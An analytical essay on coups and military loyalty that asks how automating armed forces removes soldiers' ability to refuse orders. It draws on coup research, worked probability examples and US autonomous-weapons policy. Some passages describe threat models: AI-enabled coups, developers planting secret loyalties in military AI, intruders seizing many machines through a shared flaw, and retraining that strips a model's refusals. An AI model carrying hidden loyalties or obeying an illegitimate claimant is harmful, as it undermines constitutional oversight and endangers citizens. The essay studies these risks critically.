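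They cite studies that found fewer coups during wars and international crises. These findings are consistent with their model but do little to confirm it, because soldiers at the front also have less opportunity to seize the capital.

A more important limitation for the question of whom troops obey is that the general's soldiers make no choices. They follow him against the enemy or the ruler, so in this respect they resemble a fully automated force more than a real army. McMahon and Slantchev acknowledge that plotters must win over or neutralise other units, and that this may be harder in a large, complex army, but they omit this problem to keep the model simple, whereas Singh starts with it.

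*Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (Paine 2022) adds another way for an army to be disloyal. Besides staging a coup, it can fail to defend the ruler against an uprising or rebellion. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a general who loses to the threat gets nothing. A general facing peaceful protesters may instead expect to keep his post under the government they would form. A growing threat could then make him less loyal to the ruler, because he can let the protesters remove her without the risks of a coup. The colonel makes a similar choice when he refuses to clear the square but does not take orders from Brandt.

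### The price of loyalty

Rulers can also try to buy loyalty. In the example with a threat of 1, the general would remain loyal if his benefit rose from 0.25 to 0.425 of the value of ruling. McMahon and Slantchev treat that benefit as part of the social order, at no cost to the ruler, but the figure gives an idea of what she might have to pay if it came from her budget.

In work summarised by McMahon and Slantchev, Daron Acemoglu, Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni modelled in 2008 why officers may not believe a promise to keep paying them. An autocrat needs a well-paid army to repress opponents, but a new democracy does not, so officers expect it to reform the army and cut their pay. Because the democratic government cannot convincingly promise otherwise, the officers may stage a coup to stop the transition before they lose their position.

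McMahon and Slantchev reply that no government can disband an army overnight. As long as the officers could still stage a coup, the government has a reason to keep paying them. This argument seems right for the first months of a democracy, but less so later, when the government may have replaced the old commanders or built up a police force. Officers who foresee this have a reason to stage a coup before it happens.

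Military spending also has two effects that are hard to separate. Higher salaries make the existing government more attractive to officers, while more tanks make a coup easier. Powell hypothesised in 2012 that better-funded armies would attempt fewer coups but succeed more often. McMahon and Slantchev report that his results supported the first idea but not the second. They object that he used total military spending, which combines pensions and tanks, so his results cannot show whether equipment makes a coup more likely to succeed.

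### Whether coups restore order or democracy

Officers often promise to restore order and return power to voters. Wikipedia's *Coup d'état* summarises research finding that coups since the Cold War have led to democracy more often than earlier ones did, but that most still perpetuate authoritarian rule. Both findings would be true if, for example, the share of coups that led to democracy had risen from one in ten to three in ten.

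Some of the disagreement about coups and democracy comes from comparing different starting points. A coup against a dictator can lead to elections, whereas a coup against an elected government ends a democracy, at least for a time. Mauritania had both kinds within a few years. The officers who removed its longtime ruler in 2005 held elections and barred soldiers from running. Powell and Thyne cite a 2008 coup there as an example of one that seems to have derailed democracy.

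An election held after a coup is also weak evidence of democracy if the junta controls who can run or win. Recent juntas have often postponed even these elections. Sayed reports that the military rulers of Mali and Burkina Faso indefinitely postponed elections due in 2024, and that Chad's leader added two years to a transition he had promised to finish in 18 months.

The favourable evidence therefore gives limited support to the armies of Brazil, Turkey and Thailand. Brazil's generals removed a dictator in 1945, and an election followed. But the governments that the armies removed in Brazil in 1964, Turkey in 1960 and Thailand in 2006 had come to power through elections, so results from coups against dictators are a poor guide to what those interventions achieved.

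Repeated coups also cast doubt on armies' claim to restore order. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* reports Singh's finding that an army that has staged a successful coup is much more likely to attempt another. Poverty and weak institutions may cause both coups, but the pattern gives little reason to believe that one intervention usually settles a country's conflicts. A successful coup can also persuade officers and civilians that another would be an acceptable way to settle the next conflict.

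### Refusals that leave no record

Coup datasets record attempts, so they can miss cases in which a commander's refusal prevents one. Few events reveal more about whom an army will obey than Brazil in December 2022, when Bolsonaro never signed his decree after two service commanders withheld their support. Powell and Thyne's rules would exclude the episode because the sitting president was trying to keep power, and because the rules omit attempts that come to light only in later trials.

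A refusal to obey can also bring down a president without an obvious coup. In the Philippines in 2001, President Joseph Estrada lost office after army commanders said they would no longer follow his orders. Counting this as a coup treats a refusal to obey as a seizure of power, but leaving it out of the data omits a case in which officers helped decide who governed.

The Cline Center also counts conspiracies, which recovers some of the missing cases. But it can count only the plots that someone discovered or reported, and governments may have invented some of those.

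The missing cases could be numerous enough to change the results. Suppose 100 generals ask their colonels about removing the president. In 60 cases the colonels say no and the general drops the idea. The other 40 go ahead, and 20 succeed. A list of attempts would show a success rate of one half, although only a fifth of the plans worked, and it would omit 60 of the 80 that failed.

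## What automation removes, by argument and calculation

A general who wants to remove a president has to win over colonels, and a president who wants to void an election has to win over generals. In a fully automated force, either would need only the holder of the authorisation key, which is the credential or configuration that determines whose orders the machines accept. Any claim about how such a force would behave is an inference.

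### Machines that obey one person

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is a report from Forethought, a research institute that studies advanced AI. It starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to fight for them and officials to run their offices. The reluctance of these people to carry out illegal or unethical orders has limited rulers throughout history. The report argues that if machines completely replaced the soldiers and obeyed one person, that person could stage a coup without any human support.

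Forethought does not expect this to happen by default, because there would be pressure to build machines that follow the law. It gives three reasons why that pressure might fail:

- The head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, and so has a respectable reason to demand the machines' obedience.
- Designers may find it hard to specify what a machine should do when the authorities disagree about what is legal, and people may not trust a machine to overrule a commander who insists that his order is lawful.
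- A war, or the threat of one, may rush governments into using machines before anyone has settled these questions.

In one of its scenarios, officials buy robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. They train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but never decide which takes priority, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders.

In a 2025 AXRP podcast interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says he thinks current American law might allow the military to program robots that simply follow the president's instructions, since nobody has ever expected a drone to check whether an order is legal. He thinks such an army would defeat the purpose of the constitution's limits on the president's control over the military, but he is not confident that the wording forbids it.

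Better legal programming would not resolve a disputed command. If Adler and Brandt both claim to be president, even a robot garrison that follows the law perfectly needs someone to specify which of them holds the office.

The machines may also obey someone other than the person the government intends. Forethought warns that a developer could build in a secret loyalty to himself, or that an intruder could take over many machines through a shared software flaw. Inspectors would have trouble ruling this out. Inspectors under a Cold War arms treaty could tell a banned missile from a permitted one that looked identical by measuring the neutrons it gave off. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that AI systems have no comparable test.

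Forethought's argument assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons design, and robots that can do everything a soldier does. Given those assumptions, it follows almost by definition that soldiers could no longer block an order by refusing it. The claim that governments would deploy such machines with too few safeguards is a forecast, supported by competition between states and the ordinary ambitions of leaders. Both are real, but they do not show how a particular government would write its rules.

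### Discretion lost without a plot

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that security forces tie a state to its people in two ways, and that automation weakens both even if nobody wants it to. A government cannot badly mistreat the forces, or the part of the population they come from, because the forces may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. The forces can also refuse particular orders, either as an organisation or as individuals.

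Governments have reason to automate because their rivals are doing it and machines may cost less than officials in the long run. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI systems, if people manage to control them, do not take bribes, build independent power bases or defy a superior out of personal conviction. A minister who has dealt with disloyal generals would find this attractive. But a machine that cannot defy orders out of conviction also cannot refuse on those grounds to carry out a massacre.

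They also expect AI to help a state predict protests and break them up before they grow. Fewer soldiers would then face a crowd and have to decide whether to shoot, so automation would remove some of the occasions for refusal as well as the people who could refuse.

This account is harder to test than Forethought's because it describes a slow drift rather than a single event. But it covers a case that stories about plotters leave out. A law-abiding government could automate its army for sound military reasons, lose an election and hand its successor a force that nobody can restrain.

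### What happens to each function

In a constitutional crisis, an army may choose between rival claimants to office, refuse an order, deter a president who cannot predict what it will do, or remove the civilian government and rule.

Automation moves the choice between claimants to whoever can change the authorisation key. If Adler controls the key when the congress swears in Brandt, the machines keep carrying out Adler's orders and there is no arbiter. If a separate official has to transfer the key on inauguration day, that official takes over the colonel's role, but for the whole army instead of one garrison. A technician or the company that builds or maintains the system might end up with the same power.

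Automation removes the soldiers who could refuse an order and the colonels who could delay it. A key-holder other than the claimant could still refuse, and designers could program limits, such as a ban on firing at unarmed crowds. But designers have to choose these limits before they know the circumstances, and someone with enough access could remove them later.

If Adler holds the key, deterrence mostly shifts from her to officers planning a coup against her, who would have more to fear than before. She has much less reason to doubt that the garrison would obey her. Forethought suggests that a head of state could even ask AI advisers whether the machines were loyal enough to support a coup. She might still fear a hacker or a disloyal developer, but that fear would not depend on whether her order was lawful.

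Only an officer who held the key to the automated forces could still remove the civilian government and rule. He could do so more easily than any past junta, because he would not need colonels to agree with him and would have no junta rivals like those General Gürsel expelled in 1960.

### Twenty units and one key

A small calculation shows how much depends on the number of people who decide. Suppose that a claimant needs sixteen of a country's twenty army units to control it, and that each unit's commander complies with probability 0.7. If the commanders choose independently, the chance that exactly k of them comply is

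C(20, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(20 − k),

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to pick k units out of twenty. Adding the results for 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 gives 0.130 + 0.072 + 0.028 + 0.007 + 0.001, or about 0.24.

Now suppose the government automates ten units and places them under one key, whose holder also complies with probability 0.7. If the holder refuses, the claimant can get at most ten units and fails. If the holder complies, the claimant needs six of the ten remaining commanders and gets them with probability 0.85. The claimant's overall chance of success is 0.7 × 0.85, or about 0.59.

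| Who decides | Claimant's chance of getting sixteen units |
|---|---|
| Twenty independent commanders | 0.24 |
| Ten independent commanders, and one key-holder for the other ten units | 0.59 |
| One key-holder for all twenty units | 0.70 |
| The claimant, who holds the key to all twenty units | 1 |

An average of fourteen units comply in each of the first three rows. The claimant's chance rises across them because she needs more than the average, and a single decision-maker delivers either all the units or none. If she needed only thirteen units, twenty independent commanders would give her a chance of 0.77, slightly better than with a single key-holder. Putting many units under one key therefore always helps a claimant who holds the key herself, but does not always help one who depends on another key-holder.

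The figure of 0.7 represents an order that most commanders would accept but many would refuse. Varying the figure shows what purpose a large number of commanders serves.

| Chance that each decision-maker complies | Chance with twenty independent commanders | Chance with one key-holder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.006 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.000006 | 0.3 |

Twenty commanders will almost certainly carry out an order that nearly all of them accept, and almost certainly block one that most of them reject. A single key-holder is a much less reliable check, because an officer chosen at random still has a 30 per cent chance of accepting an order that seven in ten officers would refuse.

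### Why commanders' choices move together

Real commanders do not choose independently, so 0.24 is too low for most armies. Officers attend the same schools, watch the same broadcasts and want to avoid ending up on the losing side, a motive central to the coordination model of coups. They may also receive the same legal advice. Ghiotto traces how a president's order would pass from one American commander to the next, each of whom has to judge whether it is lawful. These judgments are not independent checks if government lawyers have given the order what he calls a "gloss of lawfulness", because every commander then sees the same opinion and has the same reason to defer to it.

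Suppose that all twenty commanders watch a broadcast before they decide. Half the time it convinces them that the claimant is winning, and each complies with probability 0.9. The other half of the time it looks like a bluff, and each complies with probability 0.5. Each commander's average probability of complying is still 0.7, but the claimant's chance of success is 0.96 in the first case and 0.006 in the second. That averages to about 0.48, twice what it was without the broadcast. If the commanders all copied the first one to declare, the chance would be 0.7, the same as with a single key-holder.

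Shared expectations can therefore make twenty commanders no stronger a check than one independent key-holder. Either is still a stronger check than leaving the key with the claimant. A president who holds the key needs no one else's agreement, while even a tightly knit officer corps can refuse together, as the units around Porto Alegre largely did in 1961.

Soldiers' expectations of one another can also protect a government. According to AXRP, Davidson thinks coups are rare in mature democracies partly because soldiers expect other soldiers to stay loyal to the constitution. Soldiers in such a country would nearly always take a coup broadcast for a bluff. Automation would threaten these countries most, because it would replace the soldiers who most reliably refuse to join a coup.

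### The same sum for a lawful government

The calculation is the same whether or not the claimant is in the right. An elected president who needs sixteen of twenty units to put down a mutiny has a 0.24 chance of getting them if each has an independent commander, and is certain to get them if he holds the key. A president also needs fewer units to stop a coup than to carry one out. If a mutinous general needs sixteen of the twenty units, a president who holds the key to five has already beaten him, because the general can get at most fifteen.

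Automation could in this way remove the army as self-appointed guardian. Goulart lost power in Brazil in 1964 as one army commander after another abandoned him, and no unit fought for Thaksin in Thailand in 2006. If either man had had sole control of a fully automated force, the generals would have had no forces to use against him.

The benefit depends on who holds the command key when someone attempts a coup. Bolsonaro was still Brazil's lawful commander in December 2022, so a key assigned to the president would have been his until the end of the year. He would not have needed to ask the service commanders, two of whom turned him down. If the General Staff headquarters that Turkey's plotters captured in 2016 had contained a working key, machines would presumably have accepted the plotters' orders as genuine.

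Whether a country gains from automating its forces depends on what its commanders respond to. If they are much more likely to comply with lawful orders than with unlawful ones, requiring twenty of them to comply protects the constitution better than any key to an automated force. If they respond mainly to their dislike of a particular party, as Thai commanders have often seemed to, they block elected governments and allow coups.

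### Whether soldiers ought to be a check

The value of what automation removes also depends on whether soldiers should be judging orders at all. Ghiotto thinks they should. In 2024 the United States Supreme Court gave presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts, and he concludes that the military ought to be the final check on a president who orders a murder or a coup. He would give soldiers a duty to disobey unlawful orders equal to their duty to obey lawful ones, and would abolish the presumption that an order is lawful. Under his proposal, an order is lawful only if

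- the person who gives it has the authority to do so;
- it has a military connection;
- it does not violate state or federal law;
- it is consistent with the values and norms of liberal constitutional democracies.

A soldier on trial for disobedience would first have to show that she believed the order unlawful. Prosecutors would then have to prove that she knew, or should have known, that it was lawful.

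Ghiotto, who served for years as a military lawyer, has little confidence in soldiers' refusal as it works today. He recalls advising a colonel who also wrote his annual ratings and promotion recommendation. He felt free to give candid advice only after he secured a university post and decided to leave the air force. One man's account is weak evidence about a whole profession, but the same incentive would apply to any adviser whose career depends on the commander they advise.

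Maurer, also a retired military lawyer, is more worried about the officers in *The Generals' Constitution in Extremis* (2025). He concentrates on orders that appear lawful but may threaten civil liberties, such as using troops against protesters. An officer who defies such an order protects civil liberties but violates civilian control of the military, and has sworn to defend both constitutional values. Maurer warns of generals who presume to "save" society from an elected leader. He cites survey research in which a surprisingly large share of Americans thought presidents should follow military leaders' advice on whether to use force, regardless of the presidents' own views.

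Even so, Maurer does not want to abolish refusal. He describes how senior officers in 2020 resisted the Trump administration's wish to use troops inside the United States. He proposes a limited "safe harbour" law that would check the president and give officers guidance they now lack.

Ghiotto and Maurer disagree less than their emphasis suggests, because Ghiotto's central example is an order to assassinate a rival, while Maurer's examples are orders that look legal. They do disagree about Ghiotto's last condition, which requires an officer to decide whether an order fits the values of liberal democracy. That officer is much closer to being a guardian than a soldier who refuses to commit murder is. Turkish generals in 1997 could sincerely have said that Erbakan's government failed that test.

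The case for soldiers' refusal is therefore strongest when they are ordered to kill or imprison people unlawfully, and weakest when officers refuse because they distrust a government's aims. A fully automated force would lose both kinds of refusal unless its designers managed to program the machines to refuse such unlawful orders. Soldiers' refusal often fails as a check, however. In Bangkok in May 1992, soldiers followed orders to shoot for three days. Machines would hardly have done worse there, but using them would have removed any chance that soldiers would refuse.

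### Operators, mixed forces and reluctant officers

People will remain as operators, mechanics and network engineers, and they can refuse orders too. A force in which any of them could stop an order would not be fully automated. How much protection they give depends on whether the claimant needs all of them or only one. Suppose that five specialists each comply independently with probability 0.7. If each controls a different essential step, the chance that all five comply is 0.7^5, or about 0.17. If any one of them can do the whole job, the chance that at least one complies is 1 − 0.3^5, or more than 0.99. Armies train substitutes so they can keep fighting after losses, which makes the second arrangement more likely unless someone deliberately designs the first.

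The objection is also weaker because a refusal to work takes time to have an effect. A mechanic who stops work today may not ground a drone that is already armed and fuelled, and a claimant may need the machines for only a few hours. Maintainers who refuse to work are more likely to shorten a regime's life than to stop it from taking power. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back because so much of society was dissatisfied with it and the country could not function without these people. He expects that sufficiently capable AI could replace them too, but that would require far more automation than a robot army.

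A second objection is that armies will mix people and machines for decades. The ten-unit example suggests that this would not make them safe. If the claimant holds the key to ten of the twenty units, she needs six of the other ten commanders, and her chance is 0.85. That chance depends heavily on how those commanders react. If seeing ten obedient units convinces them that she will win, and each complies with probability 0.9, her chance is almost 1. If they see the machines as a private guard and comply with probability 0.4, it falls to 0.17. De Bruin's research on rival security forces gives some support to the second possibility, since soldiers outside a coup sometimes have good reasons to resist it.

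A claimant may also need far fewer than sixteen units. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army did not intervene, and Davidson suggests that 10 per cent of the forces could be enough if the other 90 per cent did nothing. In a settled democracy, each of twenty commanders might have a 0.01 probability of joining a coup, so the chance of finding at least two who would is about 0.02. A claimant who holds the key to two automated units already has that many. Her success then depends on whether the other eighteen commanders act, and an army whose standing rule is to stay in barracks during a crisis would be badly placed to stop her.

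Finally, officers may resist being replaced. They have often defended their careers and budgets, and a president who announced plans to replace them might provoke the coup he wanted to prevent. Their resistance could slow automation considerably in countries where the army is politically strong. It is less likely to stop automation where generals fear a foreign enemy with better machines, the pressure that both Forethought and Kulveit and colleagues expect to drive the change. Senior officers might also welcome troops that never mutiny, and they have less to lose at first because robots would replace privates and drivers long before generals.

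Officers who resist automation to protect their careers are not doing it to defend the constitution. They would resist as readily under a lawful president as under a would-be dictator, and might stop if the would-be dictator promised them control of the automated forces.

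## Rules, deployed systems and tests of AI models

By December 2026 some weapons could pick their own targets, but armies still relied on people to send them, and those people could refuse. The United States is a useful case for judging how long that may last. Its government spent the year revising its rules on how much commanders may leave to AI, whom the AI should answer to, and whether the companies that supply it may keep a way to switch it off. The officials who wrote these rules seem to have had foreign enemies in mind, and they probably did not plan for how a dispute over who is president would test the rules.

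### What the machines decide now

The International Committee of the Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select a target and use force against it without further human intervention. As Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* explains, a remotely piloted drone does not fit this definition. Neither does software that recommends a target but leaves the decision to fire to an operator.

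The number of drones in a war is poor evidence of how much of the fighting is autonomous. Drones cause about 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to an estimate in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, but a pilot who guides a drone all the way to its target can still decide not to strike.

A Russian strike on 6 July 2026 is better evidence. A drone hit a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. According to a New York Times investigation summarised by Outlook India, operators directed the drone towards the station, where it chose a specific target, probably the propane tanks. Investigators found a small Nvidia computer in the wreckage, with software that appeared to use visual recognition. Ukrainian commanders, who are not neutral, helped examine the wreckage, but the hardware makes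 their account plausible.

If they are right, a machine made the last choice in that attack, but the operators could still have refused to launch the drone. In a domestic crisis the launch matters most, because a soldier who refuses to send a drone towards a crowd prevents the attack, whether a person or a machine would have picked the exact target. So an army with autonomous weapons can still depend on its soldiers' obedience, although a soldier who changes his mind after the launch may be too late to stop the attack.

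### From starting an attack to watching one

The Pentagon expects machines to take over more of these decisions. It revised its principles for choosing targets in April 2026 without announcing the change, and Bloomberg News described the document that June in a report carried by NDTV. The document describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates each action, and future systems as ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

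A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The doctrine describes a possible future and the official described the present, so both statements can be true. But outsiders cannot check the official's claim, and its scope depends on which decisions the Pentagon considers critical. The doctrine warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them.

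When soldiers monitor attacks instead of starting them, doing nothing no longer prevents an attack. Suppose President Adler voids an election she lost and gives her garrison software that selects vehicles to disable. The software selects the cars bringing her rival, Brandt, to the palace. If a lieutenant has to start each attack, she can pretend the data link has failed, and the cars get through. If the software starts the attack and the lieutenant only monitors it, the same excuse lets the attack go ahead. To stop it, she has to enter a veto, which her superiors can see.

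Delay is probably the safest way for a junior officer to refuse an order, but monitoring machines takes away most of her chance to do so. An officer who watches 30 machines, each starting one action a minute, has only two seconds to judge each action. She may have a button that stops all of them, but pressing it would be open defiance.

The doctrine keeps commanders responsible for the "priorities, effects, and timing" of attacks in their area. This gives a commander who fears a court-martial a reason to limit what his machines do, but it gives his subordinates no new way to restrain him.

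### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. Many people, including some officers, have believed it requires a human to approve every attack. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said the policy required a person "within the decision cycle". *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, called him "simply wrong". When the Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023, Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told reporters that it did not prohibit developing any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense.

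The directive requires reviews to ensure that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, reports that people who authorise or operate the weapons must also take appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. The public cannot tell how strictly the department applies the reviews, as a spokesperson declined to discuss the process for any particular weapon in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The department can also waive its own rules, and Congress's defence act for 2026 includes a section on notification of such waivers, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

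In June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered a new version of the Pentagon's 2023 document within 90 days, by 3 September, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes how this fairly obscure document became central to the argument about military AI. It is unconfirmed whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so the 2023 text is the latest confirmed version.

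The memorandum also requires a review of the directive every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive has never had a fixed revision cycle before. Annual reviews make sense for a technology that changes this fast, but they make any safeguard in the directive less secure, because the department can rewrite its own directive without a vote in Congress.

Specialists also disagree about what the directive should cover. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, finds no agreement on the existing definitions and wants to update them while keeping their basic structure. *Defining Autonomy* would treat the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system in its own right. The wider definition seems better for protecting an officer's ability to refuse, because an officer who approves every shot has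 little real discretion if software has already decided which people appear on her screen and labelled them hostile.

Even a strict rule on human judgment would leave open whose orders the human follows. An operator loyal to Adler could exercise careful judgment over every shot at Brandt's guards. Senator Mark Kelly's amendment to the annual defence bill would ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). It has the same limit, because it would guarantee that a person could refuse to fire, but a claimant could give that job to a loyal operator.

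### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The organisers, Owen West and Max Strasiser, sent senior leaders a one-page schedule on 30 November. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, gives the main dates:

- by 4 December 2026, guidance to the forces, and instructions to the services on career fields for robotics;
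- by 31 December, talks with Congress about the command's powers over purchasing and other matters;
- by 7 January 2027, a nominee for commander;
- by 1 October 2027, a command able to begin operating.

Accounts differ on whether Congress has to approve the new command. Vincent writes that it needs authorisation by statute. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says that the president can create it under an existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, and that only the special budget and purchasing powers may need new legislation. The second account is more convincing because it cites the law and a precedent, Trump's re-establishment of Space Command in 2019. The Senate would still have to confirm the commander.

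If Congress does not legislate, the schedule's fallback is that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, "can delegate available authorities as necessary". A Senate committee has proposed its own version, a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with a separate budget line and more limited purchasing powers. A statute would let Congress set conditions, including rules on who may change the credentials that machines accept. Congress loses much of that leverage if Hegseth relies on delegated powers.

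The command's approved mission is mostly to build and sustain unmanned forces, so it would not automatically control every American drone. The National Law Review expects most of the money and purchasing to stay with the army, navy and air force. Even if its commander never ordered a drone to attack, the command could influence how drones recognise a valid order, because it would coordinate the design of so many of them. A common authorisation system would be cheaper to run and easier to use in battle than a separate one for each service, but someone claiming command of the forces might then need only one key instead of several.

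The army has moved fastest, or at least most publicly. In October its acting secretary ordered faster work on autonomous combat vehicles, reconnaissance, supply boats and systems for breaching obstacles, for delivery to units by the 2028 fiscal year. Most of these would be little help in holding a capital, but armed vehicles could block streets or surround a parliament. The plans reduce the need for drivers and gunners, but they also expand career fields for robotics, so for some years they will create new specialists who can refuse orders.

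### The chain of command in NSPM-11

The June memorandum directs the Pentagon to adopt AI systems that "respect the chain of command". It defines that chain as the "properly designated succession of individuals" through which people exercise authority to achieve a lawful objective.

This definition works well as long as everyone agrees who made the designations. If Adler and Brandt have each appointed their own ministers and generals, an engineer cannot use it to work out which appointees a machine should recognise.

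The word "individuals" suggests that software cannot be a link in the chain. But the memorandum sets no minimum number of people, so a chain of a president and one operator who controls every drone would qualify. Its opening section traces public trust in the military to a chain that runs from the democratic process, through civilian and military leaders, to "the men and women who carry out the mission", whom a fully automated force would replace.

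The requirement of a lawful objective is more useful to someone who wants to refuse. An officer could argue that an order to void an election falls outside the chain of command because its objective is illegal. However, the memorandum does not specify who decides whether an objective is lawful, and its last section states that the memorandum creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

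The memorandum also does not mention elections or attempts to stay in office illegally. It forbids using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unauthorised or unlawful surveillance, and repeats that AI must operate within the law. A self-coup would violate that general duty. The memorandum ordered a classified annex within 90 days, so its public text may not contain all the relevant rules.

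The rules on suppliers are more concrete. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on. Companies also may not materially change such a system without the federal government's knowledge and approval.

There is a good military reason for this rule. A company that could shut down a system during a battle would have power over soldiers' lives, and so would an intruder who broke into the company's network. The rule would also help against the secret loyalties that Forethought warns about.

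The same rule removes a possible check on a president. The government keeps the ability to monitor and correct the systems, which the memorandum calls "controllability". If Adler's officials occupy the defence ministry during the dispute, they will have that ability, and a supplier that recognised Brandt would have no lawful way to interfere. The memorandum requires the approval of "the Federal Government", which both Adler and Brandt claim to lead.

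A company that promises by contract not to disable a system might still be able to do so, perhaps through its update channel. The memorandum lets agencies meet the requirement "through contractual clauses or other means", so an agency could comply by adding a clause without finding out what the supplier can do.

### A supplier that refused a use

NSPM-11 followed a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In early 2026 the Pentagon decided that its AI suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models, as Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

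Trump then ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic. Hegseth labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a term officials normally use for foreign threats. By early June Anthropic had filed two lawsuits alleging illegal retaliation, according to MeriTalk's *White House Orders AI Push Across National Security Agencies*. Later rulings may have changed the legal position.

Anthropic argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. The first argument will weaken as the technology improves, but the second does not depend on how well the machines work. Requiring a human decision would also keep someone in place who could refuse an order.

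The government holds, in the "any lawful use" policy and in NSPM-11, that troops must be able to count on their tools and that the law should set the limits on using them. Voters did not choose Anthropic's managers, and a company that could veto a lawful policy would have some of the power that armies have claimed over elected governments, with no more right to it than the armies had.

That objection would be strong if Anthropic were the only supplier or had switched off a system already in use. But it refused to agree to certain uses, and the government could look for another supplier. NSPM-11 itself calls for AI from multiple vendors, partly to avoid depending on one. Cancelling a contract because its terms are unsuitable is also easier to justify than applying a label meant for foreign threats.

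In a constitutional crisis, the two sides disagree about what is lawful, and the president's lawyers will usually give their opinion long before a court does. A supplier that had agreed to "any lawful use" would therefore have little basis for refusing an order that came with a legal opinion.

The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, subject to waivers of up to a year. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*, a law firm's analysis, interprets this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum does not mention usage limits, but the timing makes that interpretation plausible.

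Anthropic's refusal resembles a soldier's refusal to commit a certain kind of act. The company ruled out some uses in advance, without having to decide who was president. The refusal is a weak check on a claimant to the presidency, because the government needs only one capable supplier to agree.

Some suppliers also have close ties to one possible claimant. Baykar makes Turkey's best-known armed drones, and its chairman, Selçuk Bayraktar, is President Erdoğan's son-in-law. The family tie makes the company unlikely to resist if Erdoğan ever gave an unlawful order, but it does not show that Baykar could control drones it has already delivered, or that it would do so for him.

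### Refusal built into the model

A developer can also try to train the model itself to refuse to help with an illegitimate seizure of power. Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, compares such a refusal to a soldier's. If the training worked, it could restore some of the protection lost when machines replace soldiers.

The comparison holds only if the model keeps its training. A general can punish a colonel who refuses an order but cannot quickly change his convictions, whereas an agency that can retrain a model may be able to remove a refusal it dislikes. NSPM-11 requires AI to be "steerable", which it defines as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards chosen objectives, and it allows agencies to customise commercial models or develop their own. Officials could also argue that a refusal the developer trained into a model is a way for the company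 to prevent the model's use, which the memorandum forbids.

Disputed command also makes it harder for a model to recognise an illegitimate seizure of power, which it must do before it can refuse to help with one. Adler will tell the model that Brandt's supporters are staging a coup, Brandt will say that Adler has already staged one, and both can supply documents to support their claims.

### What tests would have to measure

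The memorandum gave officials 120 days to propose standard methods for testing national security AI. It defines several qualities that such systems should have. A reliable system performs as required, and a robust one keeps performing in varied conditions. Steerability and controllability concern the ability to shape and correct a system's behaviour. None of the definitions covers who may give the orders, so a machine that obeyed a usurper perfectly could score well on all of these qualities.

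AI systems also need checking after deployment, because an update can change how they behave. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects and published the results on 14 October 2026. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on three of the ten projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. Officials on four said their requirements did not match the department's guidelines on responsible AI, which encourage such monitoring.

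Ten projects are too few to represent the whole department, and some were at an early stage. The staffing figures are stronger evidence. The office that helps teach those guidelines had permission in 2023 to hire ten people, and by February 2026 it had filled three of the positions. If it cannot keep up with ordinary safety guidance, it is unlikely to notice a change in whose orders a system accepts.

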